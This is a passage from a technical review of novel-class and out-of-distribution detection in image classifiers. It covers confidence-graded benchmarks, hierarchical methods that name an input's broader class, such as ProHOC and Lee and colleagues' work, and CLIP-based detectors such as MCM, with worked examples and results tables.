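| WordNet, T45 | 90 | 63.4% | 68.1% | 70.2% |
| WordNet, T50 | 140 | 62.3% | 66.3% | 69.5% |
| By hand | 356 | 69.6% | 75.9% | 67.5% |

OODL is the best of the three under the first four rules and the worst under the last. The hand-labelled test also adds pictures from another scene collection, so the new assignment may not explain the whole change.

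Recalcati and colleagues warn that some of the hand labels may reward the network's mistakes. The classifier labels most dogs and other pets as a veterinarian's office or a kennel, apparently with little influence from the background. If the annotators count such a class as known, a confident wrong answer improves the detector's score.

The automatic version still relies on a hierarchy, so it has the same faults as WordNet. Recalcati and colleagues found that WordNet's similarity measures do not adequately capture the relation between an object and the scene it belongs to. The hand labels capture that relation, but they depend on the annotators' judgement.

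### Grading classes by a network's confidence

A third approach grades each novel class by how confidently a particular classifier mislabels it. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, take 200 pictures of each candidate class from ImageNet-21K. They use 150 of these to calculate the class's severity, which is the classifier's average confidence on them:

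s(y) = (1/150) × Σ κ(x)

Here κ(x) is the confidence on picture x, usually the top softmax value. The classes are sorted by severity and formed into groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes. Eleven groups are then selected at evenly spaced percentiles and numbered from 0 (easiest) to 10 (hardest). The other 50 pictures of each class are used for testing.

Galil and colleagues built a separate test of this kind for each of 525 ImageNet-1K classifiers to avoid a bias in an earlier test, ImageNet-O. Its designers had chosen pictures that were hard for a ResNet-50, and all the other classifiers did better on ImageNet-O than the ResNet-50 did.

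AUROC fell as severity rose, and at level 10 it was close to chance. Most classes appeared at every level for at least one classifier, so Galil and colleagues concluded that hardness is "usually subjective". The viceroy butterfly is an exception. It looks almost the same as the monarch, a known class, except for a black line across its hindwing, and every classifier labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

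People still decide which classes to grade. Galil and colleagues first removed every ancestor and descendant of a known class in WordNet, then removed classes that usually appear with a known one, such as "pool table" with "pool ball". Users can also choose whether to remove classes that look like a known one, as the viceroy looks like the monarch and a cue ball looks like a ping-pong ball. A user who removes the viceroy accepts "monarch" as an answer for it.

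### Near by one measure, far by another

These measures can disagree about the same pair of classes.

| Novel class | Known class | Near because | Far because |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | Bedroom | People expect to find one in the other | WordNet's paths mostly miss the connection |
| Telescope | Bank vault | The scene classifier confuses them, probably because both are round | They have little in common in meaning |
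| A butterfly that looks unlike a monarch | Monarch | CLIP may link them because both names contain "butterfly" | An ordinary classifier can tell them apart by sight |

The last row is Galil and colleagues' hypothesis for why CLIP was among the best in their tests at detecting easy novel classes but fell below the median classifier at level 10.

A whole dataset can also be near by one measure and far by another. Researchers have long used iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures as far sets for ImageNet-1K. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) used CLIP's features to compare pictures from these sets with ImageNet's. A similarity threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet pictures also accepted between 93.7% and 99.3% of the pictures from these sets. By this measure, nearly all the "far" pictures are about as close to ImageNet as its own pictures. Contamination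 may explain part of this, although De la Jara and colleagues did not use the comparison to estimate its effect. They used CLIP's full features, so the semantic half alone might separate the sets better.

### Does grading remove the need for a cut?

Long and colleagues can plot a detector's AUROC at every semantic level without saying where novelty begins. But to compare detectors, they assume that a good one improves quickly with semantic shift and changes little with covariate shift. In an invented example, detector A's AUROC rises by 6 points per semantic level, from 50% to 92%, while detector B's rises by 3, from 78% to 99%. A has the better semantic sensitivity because its AUROC rises faster, even though B scores higher at every level.

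B is the better detector if the pictures at the lowest level show new species. But if they show African bush elephants and other members of known classes, B is wrongly flagging many of them, and A's 50% is the right result. To choose between A and B, we have to decide whether the lowest level is novel, which the scale was supposed to make unnecessary. The full curves are still more informative than a single average, because readers who disagree about the lowest level can look at the part they care about.

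Some philosophers have similarly proposed that "this is a heap" can be true to a degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections, including that the exact numbers need justification and that some cases are hard to compare. If two reddish patches differ in hue and brightness, for example, neither may be clearly redder. Grading semantic and covariate shift separately avoids one such comparison, but each scale still reduces many kinds of difference to one number.

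A working system needs a cutoff because it must either use the classifier's answer or do something else. The goal of *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) is to describe the kind of shift as well as detect it, but the paper still presents the basic task as comparing a score with a threshold.

One reply is that the cut need not mark a real boundary of novelty. The philosopher Delia Graff Fara argued that vague words have sharp boundaries that move with the speaker's interests. Designers can set a threshold to suit their purpose without accepting this theory, for instance by weighing the harm of an error against the effort of asking for help. They would first have to measure how often the classifier is wrong at each semantic distance, because the distance itself is not an error probability.

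Guérin and colleagues consider a definition based on accuracy instead, in which a set of pictures is out-of-distribution for a classifier if the classifier's accuracy on the set falls below a limit the user chooses. This is unambiguous once the user has chosen the limit and the true labels. But the definition applies to a whole set, so an operator can use it to detect declining performance but not to decide what to do with the next picture.

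### Distinctions inherited from captions and labels

The IS-OOD scale also depends on the words used to train it. ImageNet-21K has labels such as "beach" and "snow", so Long and colleagues treat a change from beach to snow as semantic, while some other benchmarks treat it as a change of background. Only styles, image alterations and lighting count as covariate changes. The researchers acknowledge this choice and invite others to change the list of captions. Moving "snow" to the covariate list will produce a different scale from the same pictures.

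CLIP is also limited by its training on captioned pictures. It may only weakly represent differences that captions seldom mention, such as the line on a viceroy's wing. Long and colleagues call CLIP a "referee" on the assumption that it has seen enough data to judge every picture in the benchmark. They also admit that CLIP aligns text and pictures imperfectly, so a matrix learned from captions may not split picture features as well as it splits text features.

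Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the choice among three versions of CLIP had little effect on how three of their four measures ranked the test datasets by distance. Rank correlations between versions were at least 0.83 on those measures. The fourth measure, which compares pictures with class names, varied so much between versions that they never use it alone. But the three versions could share the same errors, and agreement about whole datasets doesn't guarantee agreement about single pictures.

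The scale measures distance to the known pictures, whatever their labels, so the granularity of those labels doesn't affect it. If a breed classifier and a dog-and-cat classifier learn from the same photographs, a basenji has the same semantic shift for both, although only the breed classifier lacks a correct label for it. The scale is therefore useful for comparing pictures without first agreeing on labels, but it doesn't determine whether either classifier should accept the basenji.

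### Is difficulty circular?

Grading by a classifier's confidence has the opposite problem, because it depends too much on one classifier. If the detector uses the same confidence score, the classes at level 10 are hard to detect largely because Galil and colleagues selected them for high confidence, so the level cannot explain why a class is hard. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* adds that such scores measure whether a classifier is unsure which known label to choose, not whether the input comes from a new source.

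Galil and colleagues can reply that they grade each class on one set of pictures and test on another, so a few unlucky pictures do not determine the result. Their method determines the order of the levels, but not how far performance drops or how detectors differ. For their best classifier, a vision transformer, replacing the softmax score with ODIN improved AUROC by 0.4% at level 0 and by 9% at level 10.

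Giving every classifier its own test also makes comparisons harder. Galil and colleagues argue that they are still possible at the extremes. Let Z be the hardest group for classifier A and K the hardest for classifier B. If A scores higher on Z than B does on K, then A must also beat B on K, because no group is harder for A than Z:

AUROC(A, K) ≥ AUROC(A, Z) > AUROC(B, K)

The first step can fail, because the group with the highest average confidence does not always have the lowest AUROC. Suppose every known picture gets a confidence of 0.90. Three pictures of one novel class get 0.95, 0.95 and 0.20, an average of 0.70, and three pictures of another all get 0.75. The second class has the higher average and therefore the higher severity, but the detector correctly ranks all three of its pictures below the known ones, and only one of the first class's. Such reversals are probably less common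 with groups of 1,000 classes, but they are still possible.

Another way to reduce the circularity is to let some models grade the pictures and test others on them. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that link pictures and text, as graders. A grader flags an object in a picture if it gives the correct name a score below a threshold or gives another name a higher score. Objects that both graders flag are "hard", and objects that only one flags are "simple". When Lin and colleagues asked ten other models whether a picture contained a given object, most were 20% to 30% less accurate on hard items than on ordinary ones.

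The hard items are therefore difficult for more than the two models used to select them. But they mostly show common objects that are inconspicuous or look unusual, so an item can be hard without showing a new class. The graders and the tested models may also share weaknesses, since all of them were trained on large collections of pictures and text.

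## Can a detector name the broader class that a new input belongs to?

A detector that only flags a basenji as novel isn't very informative, because it would also flag a teapot. Some researchers therefore give the system a class hierarchy and ask for the narrowest class in it that contains the input. A dog-breed classifier should then label a basenji "dog", meaning a dog of unknown breed, and an unfamiliar lizard "animal".

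Knowing the broader class is often enough to act on. *ProHOC* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can recognize bicycles, electric scooters and mopeds but encounters a unicycle. Much of the car's software treats all of these as slow-moving vehicles, so that label is more useful than "unknown". In the Tempe collision, Uber's software treated unknown objects as stationary.

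### Trading detail for accuracy

The idea of giving a broader answer when unsure began with known classes. In 2012, Deng, Krause and colleagues, in *Hedging Your Bets*, proposed a classifier that answers "mammal" when it cannot tell a kangaroo from a zebra. They count an answer as correct if it names the true class or any of its superclasses. By that rule, a classifier that always answers "entity" is 100% accurate, so they also reward detail. The reward for a correct answer v, in bits, is

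r_v = log₂(number of known classes) − log₂(number of known classes within v)

A wrong answer earns nothing. The goal is to earn the highest average reward while keeping accuracy above a level that the user chooses.

In the paper's small example, "entity" divides into animals (dogs and birds) and vehicles (cars and boats). A correct answer of "dog" earns a reward of 2 bits, "animal" earns 1 bit and "entity" earns 0. The paper's algorithm, DARTS, adds the same constant λ to every reward, then picks the answer with the highest (r_v + λ) × p_v, where r_v is the answer's reward and p_v is the probability that it is correct. For example, a classifier might give a picture a 50% chance of being a dog, 40% a bird, 5% a car and 5% a boat.

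| λ | Dog | Animal | Entity | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | Dog |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | Animal |
| 10 | 6.0 | 9.9 | 10.0 | Entity |

A larger λ favours safer answers. DARTS searches for the value that just meets the required accuracy on a set of labelled pictures.

Every picture in these tests belongs to a known class, so the label "animal" means the classifier can't identify which known animal the picture shows. The classifier may also label a lizard "animal", but the accuracy guarantee does not cover lizards, because they are not a known class and Deng and colleagues estimate accuracy from pictures of known classes.

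### Stopping partway down the tree

*Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Visual Object Recognition* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the task to novel classes. A picture of a known class should get that class's label, and a picture of a novel class should get the label of its closest superclass in a hierarchy built from the known classes. If the known classes are a few breeds of cat and dog, a dachshund should be labeled "new dog" and a pika, a small relative of the rabbit, should be labeled "new animal".

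Their first method puts a small classifier at every superclass. A picture starts at the root, where the classifier labels it "dog" or "cat". If the label is "dog", the next classifier selects among the known breeds. The process ends at a known class or at the first classifier whose confidence is too low. In the second case, the method outputs "new" plus the name of that classifier's superclass.

To measure how sure a classifier is, Lee and colleagues compare its n probabilities with an even split, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

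D = Σ (1/n) × log((1/n) / p_i)

Suppose there are two dog breeds to choose from. A picture with breed probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has a divergence of 0.02, and a picture with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 has a divergence of 0.83. With a threshold of 0.3, the detector would label the first picture "new dog" and assign the second to a breed.

The classifiers have to learn to give uncertain predictions for novel classes without training on any. Lee and colleagues also train each one on pictures of known classes from elsewhere in the tree. For instance, the breed classifier learns to split its probability evenly among the dog breeds when given a picture of a cat. Cats are an imperfect substitute for unseen dog breeds, which look much more like the known breeds than cats do.

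Mistakes also accumulate down the hierarchy. If a picture has to pass five classifiers and each is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole path is right only 77% of the time. Classes with several parents cause another problem. If "husky" is listed under both "dog" and "pet", a classifier that has to choose between those two will split its probability between them, and the system may stop there and report a new class even though huskies are known.

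### One novel slot for each superclass

Lee and colleagues' second method makes one decision instead of a sequence of them. It adds an imaginary class, such as "new dog" or "new animal", under every superclass, puts these and all the known classes into a single softmax, and chooses the class with the largest value.

The new slots have no training pictures, so Lee and colleagues tried two ways of supplying them. The simpler one randomly relabels some known pictures with a superclass. Some pictures of Persian cats become examples of "new cat", and some of those become examples of "new animal". This teaches the network that "Persian cat" is the wrong answer for some pictures of Persian cats.

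The other way leaves classes out temporarily. For a picture of a Persian cat, training has three parts:

1. With only the known classes as options, the right answer is "Persian cat".
2. With "Persian cat" removed from the hierarchy, the right answer is "new cat".
3. With the whole "cat" branch removed, the right answer is "new animal".

Each picture thus serves as an example of a novel class at every level above its own class, without contradicting its real label. Lee and colleagues also combined the two methods by feeding the top-down classifiers' probabilities into the flat classifier.

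### Sixteen thousand novel classes

In their largest test, Lee and colleagues treated the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K as known. They took 860 superclasses for these from WordNet and reduced them to 396 by merging any that had only one child or contained the same known classes as another. The novel pictures came from about 16,000 other ImageNet classes, with 50 pictures from each. They also tested on AwA2, which has 40 known and 10 novel animal classes, and on a bird collection with 150 known and 50 novel species.

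A system can do better on novel classes by answering "new" more often, but it then does worse on known ones. To compare methods fairly, Lee and colleagues raised or lowered all the scores for "new" answers until each method got 50% of the known pictures right. The table shows how often each method then gave a novel picture exactly the right superclass. The baseline is a version of DARTS that they adapted to the task.

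| Method | ImageNet | AwA2 animals | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted DARTS | 10.9% | 36.8% | 40.4% |
| Random relabelling | 15.3% | 45.7% | 38.2% |
| Leaving classes out | 15.7% | 50.0% | 40.8% |
| Top-down and leaving out combined | 18.8% | 53.6% | 43.3% |

The best ImageNet result is far above the 0.3% expected from a random choice among 396 superclasses, but it is too low for most uses, especially since half the pictures from known classes were also misclassified. On CIFAR-100, however, the combined method did slightly worse than leaving classes out did on its own (22.8% against 23.7%). Lee and colleagues suggest that a hierarchy with only two levels adds little.

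Some of the errors on ImageNet may come from how the test defines novel classes. Lee and colleagues removed every class that WordNet places below a known one, but WordNet misses some overlaps, such as "police dog" and "German shepherd". If the test treats "police dog" as novel, the answer "German shepherd" counts as a mistake.

### How wrong is a nearby answer?

Exact matching counts all wrong answers equally. When the test picture showed an American foxhound, a novel class, the adapted DARTS answered "beagle", a similar-looking breed, which counts as just as wrong as "teapot". Later work therefore scores an answer by the number of links between it and the correct class in the hierarchy.

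The choice of scoring rule matters. Suppose the known classes are "husky", "beagle", "tabby" and "Siamese", and a picture shows a basenji. The correct answer is then "dog".

| Answer | Any true superclass counts | Exact match | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | Wrong | Wrong | 1 |
| Dog | Right | Right | 0 |
| Animal | Right | Wrong | 1 |
| Cat | Wrong | Wrong | 2 |

Measured by distance in the class hierarchy, "husky" and "animal" are equally bad answers for a basenji, although a basenji is an animal and not a husky. The difference may not matter to someone sorting photographs, but for someone identifying mushrooms, a wrong species could be dangerous, while "mushroom" would only be unhelpful. Researchers can separate these cases by reporting how often answers are too specific and how often they are too general. Linderman, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Fine-Grain Inference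 on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification* and found that errors on novel pictures were usually too specific, whereas those on known pictures were usually one level too general.

Their method resembles Lee and colleagues' top-down one but does not commit to a branch at each step. It multiplies the probabilities along each path from the root to a known class and provisionally picks the most probable path. It then follows that path down from the root and stops if the probability falls below a threshold. A strong signal lower in the tree can therefore make up for a weak one near the top.

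On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this gave the right superclass for 73% of novel images and the right class for 74% of known ones. These figures are much higher than Lee and colleagues', but the test was easier because it had far fewer classes and most of the novel ones were unlike anything in the training set. Linderman and colleagues had removed entire large branches of the hierarchy, which supplied 15 of the 17 held-out classes.

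A slightly different way of setting the threshold lowered accuracy on known pictures from 82.8% to 74.5%, but the average distance from the correct answer hardly changed (0.405 to 0.401). The system gave up some correct detailed answers, but it also replaced wrong detailed answers with broader ones that were closer to the correct answer.

### One network for each level

Most of the methods so far need someone to choose a threshold or decide how strongly to favour "new" answers, which is hard to do well without examples of the novel classes. ProHOC, from Wallin and colleagues, avoids this by calculating a probability for every possible answer.

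It uses a separate network for each level of the hierarchy. In the small tree above, one network learns only to tell dogs from cats, and another learns the four breeds. The first is meant to recognise a basenji as a dog by features that all dogs share, while the second is meant to have low confidence because the basenji lacks the details of any known breed.

To turn this into a probability for "new dog", ProHOC looks at what the breed network gives to the children of "dog". Let T be the total probability of those children. The missing probability, 1 − T, went to breeds of cat. Let H be the entropy of the children's probabilities after rescaling them to sum to one, which is high when the network can't decide between them. The novelty term is

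s = H + (1 − T)

Given that the picture shows a dog, the probabilities are then

P(new dog) = s / (s + T)

P(husky) = p(husky) / (s + T)

and likewise for the beagle. ProHOC multiplies these by the probability of "dog" from the network above.

Suppose the first network gives a basenji 0.95 for "dog" and 0.05 for "cat". The second gives 0.60 for "husky", because of the curled tail, 0.10 for "beagle" and 0.15 for each cat breed. The probabilities for the children of "dog" sum to T = 0.70, so the missing probability is 0.30. Rescaled to sum to 1, the two dog breeds have probabilities of 0.86 and 0.14, with an entropy of 0.41 (using natural logarithms). Adding the missing probability and the entropy gives the novelty term, s = 0.71. The probability of a new breed, given a dog, is 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.70) = 0.50. Multiplying this by the 0.95 for "dog" gives a probability of 0.48 that the input is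 a new dog breed. The table compares this with a simpler version that uses only the missing probability.

| Possible answer | Missing probability only | With entropy added |
|---|---|---|
| Husky | 57.0% | 40.4% |
| Beagle | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Dog of a new breed | 28.5% | 47.8% |
| Any kind of cat | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The simpler version, which leaves out entropy, would output "husky", but including entropy makes "dog of a new breed" the most probable answer. For a typical picture of a husky, by contrast, the breed network might give 0.95 for "husky", 0.03 for "beagle" and 0.01 for each cat breed. If the first network gives "dog" a probability of 0.99, the full calculation gives "husky" 0.83.

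ProHOC chooses the answer with the lowest expected distance from the truth, which isn't always the most probable answer. Moving the answer one step down a branch brings it one link closer to the truth if the truth lies in that branch, and one link further away otherwise. So moving down reduces the expected distance only when the branch holds more than half of the total probability. For the basenji, the dog branch holds 95%, so the answer moves down from "animal" to "dog". "Husky" holds only 40%, so the answer stops at "dog".

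### Knowing when to stop is the hard part

Wallin and colleagues built three tests by removing parts of existing hierarchies. The aircraft test has 80 known and 20 novel classes. iNaturalist19 has 721 known and 289 novel classes of living things. SimpleHierImageNet has 518 known and 80 novel classes, in a tree up to 11 levels deep.

The table compares ProHOC with Linderman and colleagues' method and with an ordinary classifier that always predicts a known class. Accuracy counts only exact matches, and distance is the average number of links between the prediction and the correct answer. Both measures give every class equal weight.

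| Test and method | Accuracy, known | Accuracy, novel | Distance, known | Distance, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, ordinary classifier | 84.7% | 0% | 0.49 | 2.00 |
| Aircraft, Linderman and colleagues | 77.9% | 14.4% | 0.40 | 1.48 |
| Aircraft, ProHOC | 78.0% | 22.7% | 0.41 | 1.21 |
| iNaturalist19, ordinary classifier | 72.4% | 0% | 0.85 | 2.23 |
| iNaturalist19, Linderman and colleagues | 68.1% | 8.4% | 0.80 | 1.76 |
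| iNaturalist19, ProHOC | 57.7% | 35.6% | 0.78 | 1.10 |
| SimpleHierImageNet, ordinary classifier | 79.7% | 0% | 0.82 | 2.12 |
| SimpleHierImageNet, Linderman and colleagues | 76.8% | 7.8% | 0.77 | 1.78 |
| SimpleHierImageNet, ProHOC | 62.5% | 30.3% | 0.96 | 1.45 |

ProHOC's answers for novel pictures were closest to the truth in all three tests, even though Wallin and colleagues gave the older method the best possible thresholds by tuning them on the test pictures. On known classes, ProHOC was 7 to 17 points less accurate than the ordinary classifier, though many of its wrong answers were correct but too general.

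Wallin and colleagues also tested a version of the system that was given the level of each correct answer, so it only had to choose among the classes at that level. Its accuracy on novel pictures rose to 68% for aircraft, 76% for iNaturalist19 and 73% for SimpleHierImageNet, two to three times ProHOC's. The networks therefore often recognise the right broad group but are bad at deciding how far down the tree to go, which requires judging at every level whether the input is new.

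The separate networks helped most with aircraft. A network trained on labels at the right level named a novel aircraft's group correctly 67% of the time, while adding up the probabilities from the network trained on the narrowest labels gave 50%. On the other two tests the gain was 2 to 3 points. Lang and colleagues found that the narrowest labels were best for noticing novel birds, so the labels that help a system notice a new class may not be the best for naming its group.

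### Adding unlabelled pictures

A wildlife project may have a few labelled photographs of each known species and a huge number of unlabelled ones, some of which show species missing from its list. *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2026) extends ProHOC to learn from both labelled and unlabelled data.

The usual way to train on unlabelled pictures is to let a partly trained network label them and keep its most confident answers. This works for known classes, but when ProHOC answered with a superclass, its confidence did not indicate whether the answer was exactly right. In 59% of these cases, though, the answer was the correct class or one of its superclasses. Wallin and colleagues therefore use a weaker label that only places a picture somewhere within a branch. If the probabilities of all the possible dog answers, known and new, add up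 to more than 95%, the picture is labelled "some kind of dog" and is used to train only the networks for that level and above.

They also noticed that correct labels tend to appear early in training. Later, the network becomes overconfident and starts to place novel pictures too far down the tree, for example by labeling an unknown bird as a similar genus. Their system tracks how many pictures join each class over time and stops adding pictures to a class after the initial surge.

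The table shows the average distance from the correct answer on iNaturalist19, with known and novel classes weighted equally.

| Labelled pictures per known class | Labelled pictures only | With unlabelled pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| All available | 0.71 | Not tested |

With 20 labels per class, the new system slightly outperformed one that used every label but no unlabelled pictures. The gains were smaller on a test of bird species and on SimpleHierImageNet, where the system with every label did as well or better. The novel classes in the test also appear in the unlabelled training pictures, so the results do not show how well the system handles a class absent from its training pictures.

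### Building the hierarchy into the features

Another approach fixes each class's position in the network's feature space before training, placing classes near each other if they are close in the hierarchy. *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Kasarla, van Spengler and Mettes, 2025) uses hyperbolic space, a curved geometry in which the amount of room grows very quickly with distance from the centre. A tree of classes fits well in this space, with broad classes near the centre and narrow ones near the edge.

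Kasarla and colleagues trained a network on half of the CIFAR-100 classes, arranging its features by a class hierarchy, and tested it on the other half. Their method reduced the average hierarchical distance between a novel class and the known class the network chose for it from 3.25 to 2.32. It also raised the AUROC for detecting the novel half from 77.8% to 82.6%. The AUROC gain is the stronger evidence for the method, because the drop in distance is partly expected when the answers are scored with a fuller version of the hierarchy used to arrange the features.

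### Different hierarchies for the same activities

All these methods need a hierarchy, and there are many to choose from. Antequera-Sánchez, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues (2026) note in *SeNeDiF-OOD* that k classes can form (2k − 3)!! trees in which every branch splits in two. The double exclamation mark here means the product of the odd numbers from 1 to 2k − 3. Four classes allow 5 × 3 × 1 = 15 trees, and ten allow more than 34 million.

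In *Hi-OSCAR*, McCarthy, Quirijnen and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of hierarchy matters. Their system recognises 19 activities, such as walking, cycling and riding a tram, from motion sensors on the lower back and forearm. There is no standard hierarchy of activities, and experts can reasonably disagree about whether running is closer to walking or to kicking. Activities with different meanings can also produce similar sensor data. For example, the body does almost the same thing when standing still as when riding in an elevator.

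McCarthy and colleagues built three hierarchies from the names of the activities, using WordNet and two language models. They built three more from the sensor data by repeatedly joining the two most similar activities or groups. They held out tram rides, cycling and sitting in turn as the novel activity. The F1 score measures accuracy on the known activities. For each activity, it combines the share of the system's answers that are right with the share of examples it finds.

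| Source of the hierarchy | AUROC, novel activities | F1, known activities |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 61.6% | 81.9% |
| ChatGPT 4.5 | 62.4% | 83.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 70.8% | 82.0% |
| Simple statistics of the sensor data | 73.5% | 83.1% |
| Distribution of the sensor values | 74.3% | 83.2% |
| Features from a trained network | 77.4% | 83.0% |
| No hierarchy | 68.3% | 83.3% |

The hierarchy made almost no difference to results on known activities but changed the novelty AUROC by up to 16 points. The WordNet and ChatGPT trees did worse than no hierarchy, although removing the hierarchy also removed part of the training method. The exact ranking of the hierarchies is uncertain because results varied by 7 to 13 points between runs and there were only three novel activities. Gemini's tree, for instance, was not significantly worse than the best one.

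For photographs, by contrast, Linderman and colleagues found little difference between two trees based on WordNet and one based on what a trained network found similar. All three reached an AUROC of 93% to 94% on their 100-class test. Names probably match appearances better for animals and household objects than for movements. The depth of the tree mattered more on the full ImageNet-1K, where, with one of their scores, the complete WordNet tree reached 74% and a tree with only two levels reached 80%. But the two-level tree has fewer broad classes to choose from, so the tree that best detects novel inputs may not be the best for naming their broader class.

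None of these comparisons shows which tree leads to better names for novel inputs. Trees are hard to compare this way because changing the tree also changes the correct answers. When Wallin and colleagues built SimpleHierImageNet, they rearranged parts of the original tree to put things that look alike closer together. In the original, "laptop" was under "portable computer", while "computer keyboard" was nine links away under "electronic equipment". The change is reasonable, since no network can learn to group things that share no visible features, but some answers that were far from correct in the old tree are close in the new one.

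Hierarchies built from data also produce groups that have no ordinary name. In one of McCarthy and colleagues' examples, the novel activity is kicking, and the system stops at a group that contains cycling and running. A user can understand this as "something like cycling or running".

### When the right superclass is missing

A system can only answer with classes in its hierarchy, which depends on which classes are known. If "beagle" is the only known dog, the training pictures for "dog" and "beagle" are the same. The network cannot learn which features belong to all dogs and which only to beagles, so Lee and colleagues merge such classes. The system can then label a husky only as "beagle", which is wrong, or "animal", which is true but vague.

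The closest superclass may also be the root, the broadest class in the tree. This is true of three of the ten novel animals in the standard version of AwA2. For those three, the best possible answer is no more informative than that of an ordinary detector that only reports "novel".

A detector needs a separate rule for inputs that don't belong anywhere in the tree. The aircraft version of ProHOC can leave such pictures at the root, which then means "not an aircraft the model can place". With this option, it correctly left 78% of pictures of office objects there, 84% of pictures of plants and animals, and 94% of a mixed set of photographs, paintings and drawings, but its average accuracy on aircraft fell from 50% to 47%. The option makes less sense for ImageNet, where the top of the tree contains classes such as "physical object" and "matter" that cover nearly everything that can be photographed.

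Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues deal with misplaced inputs by planning for particular kinds of novelty. Their system supports an app that recognises four architectural styles. It passes each photograph through a series of yes-or-no filters, which first remove unrelated pictures and later pick out monuments in unknown styles. This gives the app's operators more useful categories than "novel", but only for the kinds of unexpected picture the designers anticipated.

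### Does a broader answer make the cut matter less?

A hierarchy removes some of the conflict between label sets. The breed sorter and the dog-and-cat sorter from the beginning disagree about whether a basenji is novel, but with a hierarchy both can answer "dog". Similarly, one designer may count NINCO's fur seal as a kind of sea lion and another as a separate class, but both should accept "eared seal" as true. That answer is one step too general if the first designer is right, and exact if the second is. With a yes-or-no detector, the same answer would be correct under one designer's labels and wrong under the other's.

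A broader label can also leave it unclear whether the input belongs to a new class. ProHOC outputs "dog" whenever no single breed has more than half of the probability. This can happen with a picture of an unknown breed or a blurred picture of a husky. The difference doesn't matter to a user who only wants to find dogs, but a biologist looking for undescribed moths needs to know whether a species is new. The biologist would have to check the separate probability for a new species, which comes from the same networks, whose predictions are uncertain.

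A broad answer is more useful when the tree groups classes by what matters to the decision that follows. "Slow-moving vehicle" helps a self-driving car because everything in that group moves in a similar way. Someone who wants to eat a mushroom needs a tree that groups mushrooms by whether they are safe to eat, which could put two nearly identical species in different branches.

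## What counts as new for a model pretrained on very broad data?

A network trained only on pictures of huskies and beagles was trained on no examples of a Great Dane. A vision-language model such as CLIP was almost certainly trained on many, because its training data included 400 million captioned pictures. To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a list of class names, and CLIP finds the name that best matches each picture. Changing the list from "dog, cat" to "husky, beagle" takes seconds and no training, but it turns the Great Dane from a known class into a novel one.

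The word "novel" can therefore refer to at least three different lists or collections.

| A class is novel if it is absent from | Is the Great Dane novel? |
|---|---|
| The pretraining data | Almost certainly not |
| The labels used to train a classifier on CLIP's features | Yes for "husky, beagle", no for "dog, cat" |
| The names supplied at run time | Yes for "husky, beagle", no for "dog, cat" |

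*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) defines novelty by the class names supplied at run time, and explicitly not by the pretraining data. This is practical because few users could search hundreds of millions of captioned pictures for a class.

A model pretrained on broad data still needs a novelty detector. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that giving a model a finite list of class names brings back the closed-set assumption. The models they tested often assigned a listed name to objects outside the list.

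### Matching a picture to a list of names

The detector proposed by Ming and colleagues, maximum concept matching (MCM), puts each class name into a sentence such as "this is a photo of a dog". If s_i is the cosine similarity between CLIP's features for the picture and for name i, the score is the top softmax value:

S = max over i of exp(s_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ)

where τ is a constant called the temperature. A low score means novel.

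Suppose a picture of a Great Dane has a similarity of 0.28 to "dog", 0.20 to "cat", 0.25 to "husky" and 0.24 to "beagle". With τ = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.9, the list "dog, cat" gives a score of 0.9997, so the detector accepts the picture as a dog. The list "husky, beagle" gives 0.73, so the detector flags it. Both results are correct, since a Great Dane is a dog but not a husky or a beagle. But if the user lists only "dog", every picture scores 1, including pictures with no dog in them.

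A finer list can also make known classes look novel. If a husky has a similarity of 0.30 to both "husky" and "malamute", each name gets half the total, and the detector flags the husky as novel even though its class is on the list.

De la Jara and colleagues explain more generally how the list affects the score. When τ is large compared with the differences between similarities, as in the main experiments by Ming and colleagues, the MCM score for K names is approximately

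1/K + (highest similarity − average similarity) / (Kτ)

The score therefore depends on how far the best name stands out from the others, not on how well it matches. Suppose a list has three bird names. A picture of a gull has similarities of 0.33, 0.29 and 0.28 to them, and a picture of a car has 0.16, 0.12 and 0.11. In both cases the best name is 0.03 above the average, so the two pictures get the same score, although the gull matches the names far better.

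This makes the best detector depend on the list. With 200 bird species as the known classes, MCM wrongly accepted 23% of other pictures, while the highest similarity alone accepted only 2%. MCM probably did worse here because any bird matches most bird names fairly well, so no name stands out much. With ImageNet-1K's 1,000 varied classes, MCM did better, wrongly accepting 61% compared with 75% for the highest similarity. De la Jara and colleagues did not remove every overlap between the bird classes and the other pictures, so they treat the bird comparison as a stress test. They also found that the highest similarity got worse relative to MCM as they added more ImageNet classes to the list.

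Their remedy accepts a picture only if the original score, the strength of the match and the margin over other names are all typical of known pictures. Across five standard tests, it lowered MCM's average false acceptance rate from 42.6% to 30.5%.

### Adding competing names

CLIP can also compare a picture with names of things that are not known classes. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, introduced NegLabel, which adds about 10,000 such competing names. Its score is the share of the softmax total that goes to known names:

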